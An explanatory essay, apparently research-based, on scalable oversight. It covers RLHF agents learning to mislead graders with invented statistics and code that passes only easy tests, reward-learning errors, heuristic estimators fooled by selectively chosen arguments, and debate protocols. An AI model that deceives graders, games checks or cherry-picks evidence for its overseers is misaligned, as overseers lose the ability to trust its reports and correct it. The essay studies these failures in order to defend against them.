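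Before the agent was trained on the task-specific reward, the reading graders did only slightly better than chance. Afterward they were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. They used the full three minutes for both versions of the agent, so they had not become careless. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained agent's programs and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of graders, depending on the setting, made more errors with the trained agent. The statistical evidence is weakest for programming, which had only ten graders (p = 0.049).

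The graders' comments suggest that before training, the agent sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other, which made its wrong answers easier to spot. After training, it defended the same answer throughout and backed it with invented statistics or with quotations that didn't support the point. One grader accepted a wrong answer about academic publishing because the "statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

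### A reward model that never saw the passage

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue that much of this effect may come from faults in the training setup. They had meant to build on the experiment, and reproduced its pattern of rising reward and slightly falling accuracy. Then they noticed that each of their trained agents gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

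The reason was in the code, which gave the reward model the question, the two options and the agent's argument, but not the passage. The agent received only about the first 480 tokens of the passage, roughly a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether the shortened passages still contained enough to settle the questions, and it judged that they did not in 88.6% of the training cases and 86.4% of the validation cases. The agent therefore usually could not know the right answer, the reward model could not have recognised it, and training could improve little except how convincing the argument sounded.

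They then repeated the training with the general reward model and gave both networks the full passage. This meant replacing the original agent, Llama 2, with Llama 3.1, which can take in much longer texts. They also had the agent reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

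Because several things had changed at once, Chandna and colleagues ran an ablation, a repeat that undoes one change to see what it contributed. They kept the new model and instructions but again shortened the agent's passage and withheld it from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full text was essential to the improvement. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original pattern must have depended partly on the older model or the older instructions. No further run separated the two. In their summary, they attribute all of the reward hacking, meaning training that raises the reward at the expense of the real goal, to the missing text, which is a stronger claim than the ablation supports.

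Chandna and colleagues retrained in only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. An agent that is right 72% of the time still gives wrong answers, and human graders might find those more convincing than the wrong answers it gave before training. Only a study with new graders could settle that. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they dispute how much the original experiment shows about the size of the effect in normal training.

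Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design, and that they had never prompted, trained or rewarded the agent to deceive people. They had withheld the passage to imitate a person who has too little time to check a long article. They added that shortening inputs is common in popular training software, and that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts.

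The reply is persuasive about their intentions, but a reader without the text is a poor stand-in for a reader in a hurry. Someone with the text and three minutes can look up quotations and will catch some of the invented ones. A reward model that lacks the passage has nothing to check them against, so the agent could invent evidence without penalty. Of the three sources of approval error, missing evidence was the main one in the training signal, while unfinished computation was the one that affected the graders. The reading task therefore cannot show that training exploits unfinished computation. It does show that people who had the passage approved 65% to 70% of the wrong answers from an agent trained with a reward model that lacked it.

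### Programs that pass the easy tests

The programming task comes closer to isolating unfinished computation. In a pilot study, Wen and colleagues found that graders judged a program mostly by running simple tests, 2.4 on average. There were too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they used a rule. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest APPS tests for its puzzle, meaning those that the untrained agent's programs passed most often. The correlation between the rule's verdicts and the graders' was 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between one grader and another, and higher than the 0.49 between the graders and the full set of tests.

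The program and the puzzle together provide all the evidence needed to determine whether the program will pass all the tests, and a computer could run them all, but the reward rule runs only two. This causes a predictable error, in which a program that works on small inputs but fails on large ones gets a reward of 1 when U is 0. Training therefore doesn't favor a correct program over one that fails only the harder tests.

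The graders' own checking gave them false confidence. The trained agent's wrong programs often passed all three to five of a grader's tests, while the untrained agent's wrong programs typically failed the first. One program passed four of the grader's tests and convinced the grader that it was certainly correct, though it passed only 26.8% of the APPS tests. Wen and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to predict what graders would test. A simpler explanation is that a program shaped by two easy tests will tend to pass other easy tests.

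The trained agent's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so graders relied more on running tests. According to Chandna and colleagues, the training code cut off about 30% of the puzzle descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which could have encouraged dense code. They did not retrain the programming agent without these limits. In an earlier version of their critique, they said they would be somewhat surprised if the limits explained most of the effect on this task.

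A control experiment by Wen and colleagues supports that view. They trained another agent on the full set of tests and had people grade its programs. After training, more of its programs were correct, the false positive rate rose much less than in the main experiment, and the graders' confidence was better calibrated. If this run had the same length limits, as seems likely, the limits alone cannot explain why wrong programs from the main experiment's agent won so much more approval. The experiment is modest evidence because it had only ten graders and an agent of seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards, but it does test the relevant error, which is approving a wrong program despite having its text.

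People misjudge code even when no one has trained an agent to get past them. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 86 Python programmers judged assertions, which are statements in a program about what should be true when it runs. They judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. An agent can therefore get past programmers just by producing more of the faults they already miss.

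### Close calls and hidden differences

Much of RLHF relies on comparisons, in which a grader sees two outputs and picks the better one. If a share *p* of graders prefer the first output, the log odds are log(p/(1 − p)), which is zero for an even split and moves away from zero as the vote becomes more lopsided. The standard Bradley–Terry model gives each output a single score and assumes the log odds equal the difference between the two scores, so an even split means the outputs are equally good.

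Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, points out that an even split can also mean that graders missed the difference. A comparison may be "hard because close", when the outputs really are about equally good. It may also be "hard because hidden", when one output is much better but the reason takes effort to find. Xing describes both with one formula:

log odds = η + β · Δ.

Here Δ is the true reward gap, the difference a person would see after processing all the relevant information. This is close to a difference in ideal expectations. The attention multiplier β is zero when graders don't notice the gap at all and grows as they notice more of it. The default η covers anything that attracts votes regardless of merit, such as length, formatting or order of presentation.

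The formula comes from the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people gather information only as long as it is worth the effort. In that theory β is one divided by the cost of information, so checks that take a lot of effort get little attention. Xing presents the formula as a simplified description motivated by the theory and does not claim to derive it in general.

Suppose there is no default. A gap of 0.1 with attention of 1 gives log odds of 0.1, so 52.5% of graders prefer the better output. A gap of 2 with attention of 0.05 gives the same percentage. More votes cannot distinguish the two cases, because the votes depend only on the product of attention and gap.

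An agent trained on such votes can learn the wrong priorities. Suppose graders compare a draft program with two revisions. One has a tidier layout, which is worth 0.2 and which everybody notices, so its log odds against the draft are 0.2. The other fixes an obscure bug, which is worth 2, but graders' attention to the bug is only 0.05, so its log odds are 2 × 0.05 = 0.1. The fitted scores rank the tidier program above the repaired one, so training on them teaches the agent to favor tidier layout over the more valuable bug fix.

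Low attention also means that it takes more votes to learn which of two outputs is better. Let δ be the size of the gap between them, and again assume no default. When βδ is small, the better output gets about 1/2 + βδ/4 of the votes. With *n* votes, chance moves the observed share by about 1/(2√n). The lead becomes visible only when βδ/4 is larger than 1/(2√n), or when *n* is larger than 4/(βδ)².

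Xing proves an exact version of this. Any method that picks the wrong output with probability at most α needs

n ≥ 4(1 − 2α)² / (β²δ²)

labels. The proof measures how much one label helps to distinguish a gap of +δ from a gap of −δ. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is at most (βδ)²/2 per label, and *n* independent labels provide *n* times as much.

For an error rate of 5% and a βδ of 0.1, the bound is 324 labels. If attention falls to a tenth of its original level, the bound rises a hundredfold to 32,400. If attention is zero, no number of labels is enough. An overseer with a fixed budget may therefore learn more from a few careful graders than from many who skim.

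### Three correct majorities and a wrong ranking

Low attention can do more than slow learning down, even when most graders choose the better output each time. Xing gives an example with three outputs, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. There is no default, and *e* is a small positive number.

| Comparison | True gap | Attention | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | e | e |
| B over C | 1 | 5e | 5e |
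| A over C | 2 | e/2 | e |

The majority is right in every comparison, but no set of scores can reproduce these log odds. If A scores *e* more than B, and B scores 5*e* more than C, then A must score 6*e* more than C, but the log odds from the votes give a difference of only *e*.

The Bradley–Terry fit has to compromise. When the log odds are small and each pair gets the same number of votes, the fitted scores are very nearly those that minimise

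(r_A − r_B − e)² + (r_B − r_C − 5e)² + (r_A − r_C − e)².

Only differences between scores matter, so we can make the scores sum to zero. Setting the derivative for A to zero gives 2r_A − r_B − r_C = 2e. Since r_B + r_C = −r_A, this becomes 3r_A = 2e. The same steps for B and C give

- r_A = (e + e)/3 = 2e/3
- r_B = (−e + 5e)/3 = 4e/3
- r_C = (−e − 5e)/3 = −2e.

B now ranks above A, although most graders who compared the two preferred A. The fit spreads the inconsistency of 5*e* evenly, so each fitted difference misses the observed log odds by 5*e*/3, which is enough to reverse the order of A and B.

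If *e* is 0.4 and each pair gets 100 votes, A beats B by about 60 to 40, A beats C by 60 to 40, and B beats C by 88 to 12. A wins 120 votes in total and B wins 128. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that Bradley–Terry fitting ranks alternatives by their Borda count, which is essentially their average share of the vote against the others. B therefore ranks above A, even though A beats it head to head, because B's advantage over C is easy to notice.

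An agent trained on these scores would produce B, worth 1, when it could have produced A, worth 2. More votes would only make the fit settle more firmly on the wrong order. In this example, a developer could avoid the mistake by looking at the majorities instead of the scores. That fails when there are defaults, because a strong enough default, such as a preference for long answers, can make the majority choose the worse answer. Xing shows that if defaults can take any value, every possible set of true rewards is consistent with the same votes. A developer then needs information besides the votes to learn the rewards.

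### Looking for the pattern in Chatbot Arena

The inconsistency in the three-output example can be measured in real votes. Xing splits the observed log odds into a part that some set of scores can reproduce and a cyclic part that no set can. In the example, the cyclic part makes up 31% of the total sum of squares.

Xing applied this to votes from Chatbot Arena. Dropping ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs. The cyclic share was 4.2%. Random variation in the votes would produce some inconsistency even if the Bradley–Terry model were true, so Xing simulated the votes 2,000 times from the fitted scores. The simulated share averaged 2.5% and was at least as large as the real one in about 0.8% of simulations. This suggests that one score per model does not fully describe the votes, but the misfit is small, and the evidence for it is weaker if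 ties count as half a win for each side (p = 0.06).

Limited attention is only one possible cause of the cycles. The votes come from many people and cover many kinds of question, and Xing notes that this mixing can produce cycles by itself.

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, suggest another explanation, that similar answers are easier to compare because they differ in only a few details. In 1.8 million Arena votes, they found that votes between near-identical models were further from even than the models' scores predicted. If people overlooked small differences, those votes should have been closer to even than predicted. Log odds were 1.37 times as large as the scores implied between versions of the same model, and 1.26 times as large between different sizes of one model generation. For example, the larger version of Llama 3 beat the smaller one in 64.7%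 of decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%.

These results are evidence against attention being the main cause of the Arena misfit, at least if the differences people overlook are those between similar answers. Xing's arithmetic still holds, because the three-output reversal requires only that the multiplier vary between pairs, for whatever reason. But serious reversals seem to be rare on Arena. When Bakshi and colleagues corrected the scores for similarity between related models, the leaderboard hardly changed, and no two related models swapped places.

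Grading errors may also show up less on the leaderboard, because it averages each model over thousands of questions, while a reward model has to score a single answer to a single question. If that answer contains a hidden fault, there may be no other votes to average it out. Bakshi and colleagues leave open whether the effect they found carries over to reward models.

### How long a grader takes

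Votes alone cannot distinguish a close comparison from a hidden difference, so Xing suggests recording how graders reach their decisions. In an existing dataset, 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so they knew how much closer one bar was than the other. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the gap, while the response time carried 0.035 bits about the size. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest.

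*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses response times to train reward models. It treats a quick choice as a sign of a strong preference, so each comparison provides more information than the choice alone.

This should help most when graders can see the difference, as they can with tilted bars. A grader who never suspects a hidden fault has little reason to slow down. In the study by Wen and colleagues, the programmers made many more errors after the model was trained, but the average time they spent on a program rose only from 540 seconds to 558. A developer who measured only time would have seen a change of about 3%.

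## Estimating from supplied arguments without predictable errors

An overseer who cannot finish a calculation can still use parts of it that someone else supplies. For example, a grader with three minutes cannot read a long story but can weigh a few quotations and an argument based on them. The overseer then needs a sound rule for turning these pieces into a score.

A proof checker is a rule of this kind for complete arguments. It takes a statement and a supposed proof, and accepts or rejects the proof. It gives no verdict on the statement until somebody supplies a valid proof. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) describes a counterpart for incomplete arguments, called a heuristic estimator. The estimator takes a mathematical expression Y and a set of arguments Π, and returns a best guess at the value of Y, written G(Y | Π). With no arguments, it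 returns a default guess, which later arguments can revise.

The heuristic estimator is a hypothetical algorithm that does not look for its own arguments, so its guesses are only as good as the arguments it receives. It should respond to an argument's content the first time it receives one, without having to learn from experience that arguments of that kind are reliable.

### Two bits and their product

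Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, but their definitions are so complicated that nobody can prove anything else about them or how they are related. One simple way to estimate the product AB is to average the best proven lower and upper bounds. Those bounds are 0 and 1, so the estimate is 1/2. But AB is 1 only if both A and B are 1. If each is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and they are independent, a sensible estimate is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

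The averaging rule also gives inconsistent estimates. Whatever the two bits are, exactly one of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) equals 1, so the four must sum to 1. The rule estimates each product at 1/2, so its estimates sum to 2. Estimating each at 1/4 would give the correct total.

The guess of 1/4 relies on the presumption of independence. Unless an argument shows that X and Y are related, the estimator takes the average of XY to be the average of X times the average of Y. Mathematicians often reason this way. For example, about one in ln N of the whole numbers up to N is prime, where ln N is the natural logarithm of N. If whether *x* is prime had nothing to do with whether *x* + 2 is prime, both would be prime for about one in (ln N)² values of *x*.

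Further arguments can change such an estimate a little or a lot. If *x* is an odd prime, then *x* + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. All the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%. The same presumption predicts just as many cases in which *x* and *x* + 1 are both prime, but the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even.

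An overseer could use this method to judge a risk. Suppose an accident happens only if ten conditions hold at once, and each holds half the time. The default estimate is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. If someone then shows that two of the conditions always occur together, the estimate should double to 1 in 512.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu list several properties that a good estimator should have. Its guess for a sum should equal the sum of its guesses for the parts. If a supplied argument proves that Y is not negative, its guess for Y should not be negative. Irrelevant or repeated arguments should not change its guess. The three authors knew of no estimator that had all of these properties and also presumed independence.

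A small example shows how the requirements can clash. Let X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose the covariance, which measures how far two quantities vary together, is 0.9 for X and Y and 0.9 for Y and Z. Nobody has calculated it for X and Z, so the presumption of independence sets it to 0. The estimated average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is then 6 − 7.2 = −1.2, although a square can't be negative. Guessing 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the missing covariance raises the estimate to 0.42, which is at least possible. For more complicated cases, "Formalizing the Presumption of Independence" gives no repair that a computer could carry out in reasonable time.

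### Forecasting the effect of an unread proof

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, add the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it can predict that its estimate is probably too low, it should already have raised it. An ideal reasoner obeys this principle because of the law of iterated expectations, and the paper looks for a similar law for estimators that have done only part of the calculation.

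Their running example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, and so on through √120. With no further information, each digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so its expected value is 4.5 and the estimate for all twenty is 90. Given a proof that the sixth digit of √101 is 5, the estimate becomes 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. Given a proof for every digit, the estimator arrives at the true sum, 78.

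The first property they propose is iterated estimation. For any set of arguments Π and any smaller set Π′ contained in it,

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

In words, the estimator's prediction of its estimate after considering more arguments should equal its present estimate. Before it considers π, its prediction for G(Y | π) should therefore be 90. The proof might reveal any digit from 0 to 9, and the possible new estimates, which range from 85.5 to 94.5, average 90.

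This requirement is odd because the estimator must proceed as if it had not read a proof it has been given. The expression G(Y | π) contains the whole of π, so an estimator that read the proof there would find that the digit is 5 and could correctly answer 90.5. Iterated estimation requires the less accurate answer, 90. This puzzle does not arise in ordinary probability theory, because a reasoner who has not yet made an observation does not have its result.

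Christiano, Hilton and colleagues reply that taking an argument into account requires work that is often difficult. They want the estimator to do that work only for the arguments it has been told to use, those in Π′. Similarly, an overseer who has a report but hasn't opened it can forecast its effect only from what they have already read and thought about.

### Errors that an available estimate could have corrected

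Iterated estimation is easy to satisfy by being stubborn. An estimator that answered 90 whatever proofs it received would always be right about its own future answers. The second property, error orthogonality, rules this out. For any expressions X and Y, and any sets Π₁ and Π₂ contained in Π,

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) · G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0.

The first factor is the error that remains after the estimator has used all of Π. The second is its estimate of another quantity from part of Π. If their product does not average zero, the second factor helps predict the error, and the estimator should have used it to improve its answer.

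Let X be the sixth digit of √101, let Π and Π₁ both contain just the proof π, and let Π₂ be empty. To someone who hasn't read π, the digit could be any *d* from 0 to 9. A good estimator that has read π will estimate the sum of the twenty digits as 85.5 + *d*. Any remaining error comes from the other nineteen digits, which have no known connection with *d*, so the product of the error and *d* averages zero.

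The stubborn estimator answers 90 for every *d*, so its error tends to be high when *d* is high. The product now averages 8.25, the average of *d*(*d* − 4.5) over the ten digits. Adding *d* − 4.5 to the answer would remove the correlation, and the estimator should have made this correction when it received the proof.

The overseer who gives a bonus for Latin quotations makes the same kind of mistake, because they can see the Latin that predicts the error. With the plagiarised essay, only the agent knows what predicts the error, so an overseer could satisfy both properties perfectly and still make errors that the agent can predict. To make approval safe, the overseer would also need the agent's relevant arguments.

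### Testing an estimator from the outside

Both properties are hard to check because they concern the estimator's estimates of its own output. A programmer could satisfy iterated estimation by adding a special rule that replaces the expression G(Y | Π) with G(Y | Π′), without improving any of the estimator's other estimates. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues leave open whether such a rule could work in an estimator whose estimates also add up correctly and which respects proofs.

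The properties also help little in designing an estimator. Even the simplest equation that follows from them contains the estimator's own code, and the properties don't determine what the answer should be on an easy problem.

The paper therefore tries an alternative called accuracy, which an outsider can measure. It starts with a distribution D of problems and a predictor X, which is usually something easy to compute about each problem. An estimator *f* is X-accurate if

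E_D[(Y − f(Y)) · X] = 0.

If X is always 1, this means the errors average zero. More generally, it means adding a multiple of X to the estimate would not reduce the average squared error. Suppose Y = 2a + 3b, where *a* and *b* are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimate 3b is right on average, but its error is 2a. The average of 2a × a is 2, so anyone who knows *a* can predict the error.

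The authors had trouble with accuracy on both problems they tried. One was to estimate the average product of several related, normally distributed quantities with mean zero. The exact answer is a sum with one term for each way of dividing the quantities into pairs. Four quantities have 3 pairings, but twenty have about 655 million. An argument can consist of adding up the terms for some well-organised subset of the pairings, and an overseer with two such arguments would want to combine them.

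To find the right weights for a weighted sum, the overseer has to know how many pairings the two arguments have in common. The paper proves that calculating this number is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a large system of logical constraints. It also conjectures that no other way of combining the arguments is both efficient and accurate. Random sampling gives an approximate answer, but it can take extremely long when the two arguments overlap almost completely.

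The other problem was to estimate the permanent of a matrix. To calculate it, one chooses an entry from every row so that no two share a column, multiplies the chosen entries, and adds up the products for all possible choices. The row totals, the column totals and the grand total each lead to a different estimate. Linear regression can combine the three accurately, but it sometimes gives an impossible result. For a three-by-three matrix with a single 1 and eight 0s, it gives about −0.0025, even though a matrix with no negative entries cannot have a negative permanent. Multiplying the row and column estimates and dividing by the grand-total estimate gives the correct value, 0. The presumption of independence gives this second method a natural justification, but the method fails the accuracy test.

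Christiano, Hilton and colleagues conclude that accuracy is not an adequate substitute for the two original properties, and they have no other formal version of the principle that satisfies them. Perhaps their most serious objection is that accuracy depends on an arbitrary choice of distribution. Training makes this problem worse because it can change the distribution, as it did with the plans that all scored 0.90.

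### When the agent chooses the arguments

Even a good estimator can go wrong if someone with an interest in the result selects its arguments. Suppose a plan has 100 effects, each worth +1 or −1, and the overseer starts by treating each as equally likely to be good or bad, so the initial estimate is 0. If 45 effects are good and 55 are bad, the plan is actually worth −10. The agent supplies a proof for each good effect and nothing about the others, which raises the estimate to 45, even though every proof is valid and the estimator has responded correctly to each one.

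Iterated estimation does not prevent this because it applies only to arguments fixed in advance. A proof about effect 17, chosen in advance, is as likely to lower the score as to raise it. But the agent looks at the effects before choosing which proofs to send, so every proof it sends raises the score.

More arguments will correct the score if they cover what the agent left out. Once the overseer also has proofs for all 55 bad effects, the score is −10 and the agent can no longer change it by selecting proofs. But the correction may take a long time. After 45 of those 55 proofs, the score is still 0, which is 10 too high. With a million effects, about half of them good, selected proofs could raise the score to around 500,000, and the overseer would have to check a large share of the effects to bring it back down.

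An argument about the structure of the problem can work much faster. Showing that a single mistake makes all 55 effects bad, for instance, replaces 55 separate proofs. Christiano, Neyman and Xu hope that many quantities have an argument strong enough to keep the estimate about right, whatever misleading arguments someone adds. For example, they expect this for the number of prime pairs that differ by 2, where any large revision to the estimate would be a major surprise.

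For some quantities, no number of arguments is enough to make the estimate reliable. The paper gives the example of an infinite sum whose terms are 1/x^s for *x* = 1, 2, 3 and so on, where *s* is between 1/2 and 1 and each term has a plus or minus sign that looks random. The sum is almost certainly finite, because the positive and negative terms largely cancel. But the positive terms alone add up to infinity, and the negative terms alone add up to minus infinity. However many terms the overseer has checked, the agent can find enough further positive terms to push the estimate as high as it likes.

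Selected arguments can keep moving an estimate even when the answer has proven limits. In one constructed example, the quantity must lie between −1 and 1, but the arguments can move the estimate from near one end to near the other and back forever. An opponent who supplies counterarguments may not help either. Suppose each good effect is worth +2 and there are twice as many bad effects, each worth −1. The effects sum to zero, but one argument in favour outweighs one against.

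The overseer can sometimes do better by considering how the agent chose its arguments. Suppose the overseer knows that the agent checked all 100 effects and would have sent a proof of every good one. The 55 missing proofs mean that 55 effects are bad, and the right score is −10. If the agent had room for only 20 proofs, the overseer would learn almost nothing from receiving 20 favourable ones, because nearly every plan has at least 20 good effects. The score should stay near 0, but an estimator that ignored how the proofs were chosen would give 20. Christiano, Neyman and Xu acknowledge that a heuristic estimator cannot make this kind of correction, because it does not consider where its arguments came from.

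Another proposal, surprise accounting, penalises an argument for each computation it contains. This favours a short explanation over a long list of convenient cases, so it could help someone honestly searching for good arguments. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues note that it would not stop selected arguments from misleading the estimator.

### Estimating a network's average output without sampling

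The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where much of this work took place, has since turned to estimating a neural network's average output over a distribution of inputs, a problem on which it can measure progress. The usual method is to run the network on a random sample of inputs and average the outputs. In *Competing with sampling* (2025), ARC conjectures that an estimator with a suitable explanation of the network can do at least as well as sampling in the same amount of time. The explanation may be about as long as the description of the network.

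The estimator also has to be "mechanistic". ARC has no formal definition of the word, but the main idea is that the estimator must not extrapolate from inputs it has checked to inputs it hasn't. Suppose the default estimate is 0 and the network outputs 1 on each of a hundred checked inputs. Sampling would estimate the average over all inputs as 1. A mechanistic estimator would count those hundred outputs and keep its estimate for every other input at 0 until it received an argument for changing it.

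This rule seems perverse for an ordinary network but makes more sense for one that training may have selected to look good on the inputs people check. Understanding structure can also make rare events much easier to estimate. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is one in 10^18. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate this from about three million samples, whereas direct sampling would take about 10^18.

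ARC's clearest success so far is with networks whose weights are random. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that starts from the known distribution of inputs and works through the network one layer at a time. At each layer, it estimates the means and covariances of the neurons' activity, along with higher-order measures of how groups of neurons vary together. It mostly treats measures beyond a chosen order as zero, which extends the presumption of independence from pairs to larger groups.

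They prove that for sufficiently wide networks of fixed depth, and for small enough target errors, the method needs about 1/*n* as much time as sampling, where *n* is the number of neurons in a layer. In tests with 256 neurons per layer and equal computation, its squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's for networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller for networks with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling.

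The method was particularly good at estimating rare events. With about as much computation as running 5,695 samples, its typical error was under 30% for events with a probability of around one in 570,000. Such an event would almost never appear in a sample of that size.

These results show that a default guess can be very good, but they do not test how well an estimator uses supplied arguments, because random weights contain no learned structure to explain and the method receives no explanation. The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, with trained networks as the much harder next step. In 2025 ARC reported substantial but incomplete progress on two-layer networks with a trained second layer, where the estimator does receive information about the trained weights as advice. *A Mike's-Eye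 View of ARC's Research*, a researcher's 2026 overview, says that the group does not fully understand even one non-trivial problem of this type.

ARC's plan for trained networks is to have a separate algorithm follow the training process and record structure as it appears, rather than rely on the network to explain itself. The algorithm would take about as long as the training. Waiting until training has finished might be too late to find the structure. The overview notes that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from the code beyond what the program does.

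The estimator would accept the resulting explanation without verifying it. According to ARC, requiring verification would mean multiplying the time allowed to the estimator by the size of the network's description. For a network with billions of parameters, that would mean billions of times as much computation. The plan therefore needs an explainer with no stake in the estimate, which rules out an agent whose reward depends on it.

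## Physics debates in which nobody could find the false step

An explainer with no stake in the estimate is hard to find, because training on approval gives every agent a stake. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes using two agents with opposite stakes instead. Both agents answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and that agent wins while the other loses. Developers train the agents by repeating this game many times, and can then use the trained system's answers without holding a debate.

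In the plagiarism case, an opponent that knows which book the agent copied can win by naming it, and the judge then has to check only that book.

In one of the paper's examples, two agents debate where a traveller should go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. The first points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might have changed their mind after each statement, so the debate should continue until neither agent can change it again.

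All this depends on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which researchers would have to test in each setting. The paper's only experiment used images of handwritten digits, and the judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each image. When two competing agents chose the pixels, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. This judge lacked evidence rather than time or skill, so the result is a poor guide to whether debate can help a judge who has all the evidence but cannot work out what it implies.

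### Narrowing a dispute to one step

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, gives a small example of how a debate can settle a long calculation. A dishonest debater claims that there are 9 primes up to 20, when there are 8. To support the claim, it has to split the total into parts, say 5 primes up to 10 and 4 more from 11 to 20. Since the total is wrong, at least one part must be wrong too. Here it is the first, because the only primes up to 10 are 2, 3, 5 and 7.

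The honest debater challenges that part, and the dishonest one splits it again, claiming 3 primes up to 5 and 2 between 5 and 10. The honest debater challenges the second claim. The judge now needs to check only the few numbers between 5 and 10, where 7 is the only prime, and can ignore the rest of the count.

The amount of work saved grows quickly with the size of the problem. There are about 10^30 whole numbers up to 2^100, far too many to test one by one, but halving the range a hundred times leaves a single number. The judge has to check some additions along the way and test one number at the end.

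Irving and colleagues generalise this with a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. Replace the judge with an efficient algorithm H that reads the question *q* and the debaters' statements and returns 1 if the first debater wins. With perfect play, the first debater wins exactly when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

In words, the first debater can make an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever the opponent's reply x₁, the first debater can answer with a further statement x₂, and so on, until the judge decides for the first debater. A standard theorem shows that every problem in the class PSPACE has this form for some efficient H and some manageable number of statements. These are the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force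 a win in a game of Go with a limited number of moves. Solving that directly could take an extremely long time, but a novice can learn the answer by watching two perfect players play one game and counting the score.

A single agent that gives the judge one argument does much worse. It can settle only problems in NP, the class of problems whose correct "yes" answers have a short proof the judge can check.

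The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computation. In the dispute over primes, the honest debater needs the true count for each half to know which half to challenge. Irving and colleagues called the theorem an analogy and did not expect trained systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. They hoped it meant that the agents' abilities, not the judge's, would limit what debate could do.

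### Testing the rules on people

In 2019 a team at OpenAI that included Elizabeth Barnes, Christiano and Irving began trying out debates with people in the place of AI systems. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little mathematics. One of them asks how the water level changes as a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. (It doesn't change, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water.)

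The debaters knew more physics than the judges. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one. The judges had the whole puzzle, so they mostly lacked the skill to work it out, along with some knowledge of physics. The team dropped a question about the odd behaviour of slinkies because the debaters knew the answer from videos and could not explain it.

The team wanted judges to choose the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Free-form debates fell short of this, even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater could ignore awkward questions, pretend not to understand them or change the subject.

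Barnes and colleagues therefore introduced a fixed structure. In each round, each debater supports their position with two to four claims and may object to the other's claims. One disputed claim becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. A debater can no longer escape from a weak claim by changing the subject.

The structure exposed a problem with ambiguous words. In a debate about an iceberg containing trapped air, one debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases and water spills over. "Iceberg" could mean the ice alone, which does displace more water, or the ice and air together, which do not. When challenged, the debater could choose whichever meaning suited that part of the argument. The dispute over primes has the same problem. If "between 5 and 10" includes 5, there are two primes in the range, but then the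 debater has counted 5 twice.

The remedy was cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater saved at the moment it made the statement. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument later came under attack, so it can't adjust its answer to fit. If copies give conflicting answers, the opponent can show those answers to the judge. In debates between people, a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate can stand in for the copy. In theory, cross-examination extends debate to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long.

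Other changes dealt with incentives. A debater that wants to choose the next claim to examine must give up a small part of its score. If it knows where its opponent's mistake is, it will recover those points by winning, but a debater that keeps raising pointless questions loses a little each time.

The team also had to stop rewarding overconfidence. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true, an honest debater will say so, while a dishonest one might say 99.99%. If the prize goes to whoever gave the higher probability to the actual outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. A logarithmic score instead gives each debater the logarithm of that probability. The honest debater then averages −0.098 and the dishonest one −0.184, because the dishonest debater scores much lower when the claim is false.

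### Two pipes and Bernoulli's principle
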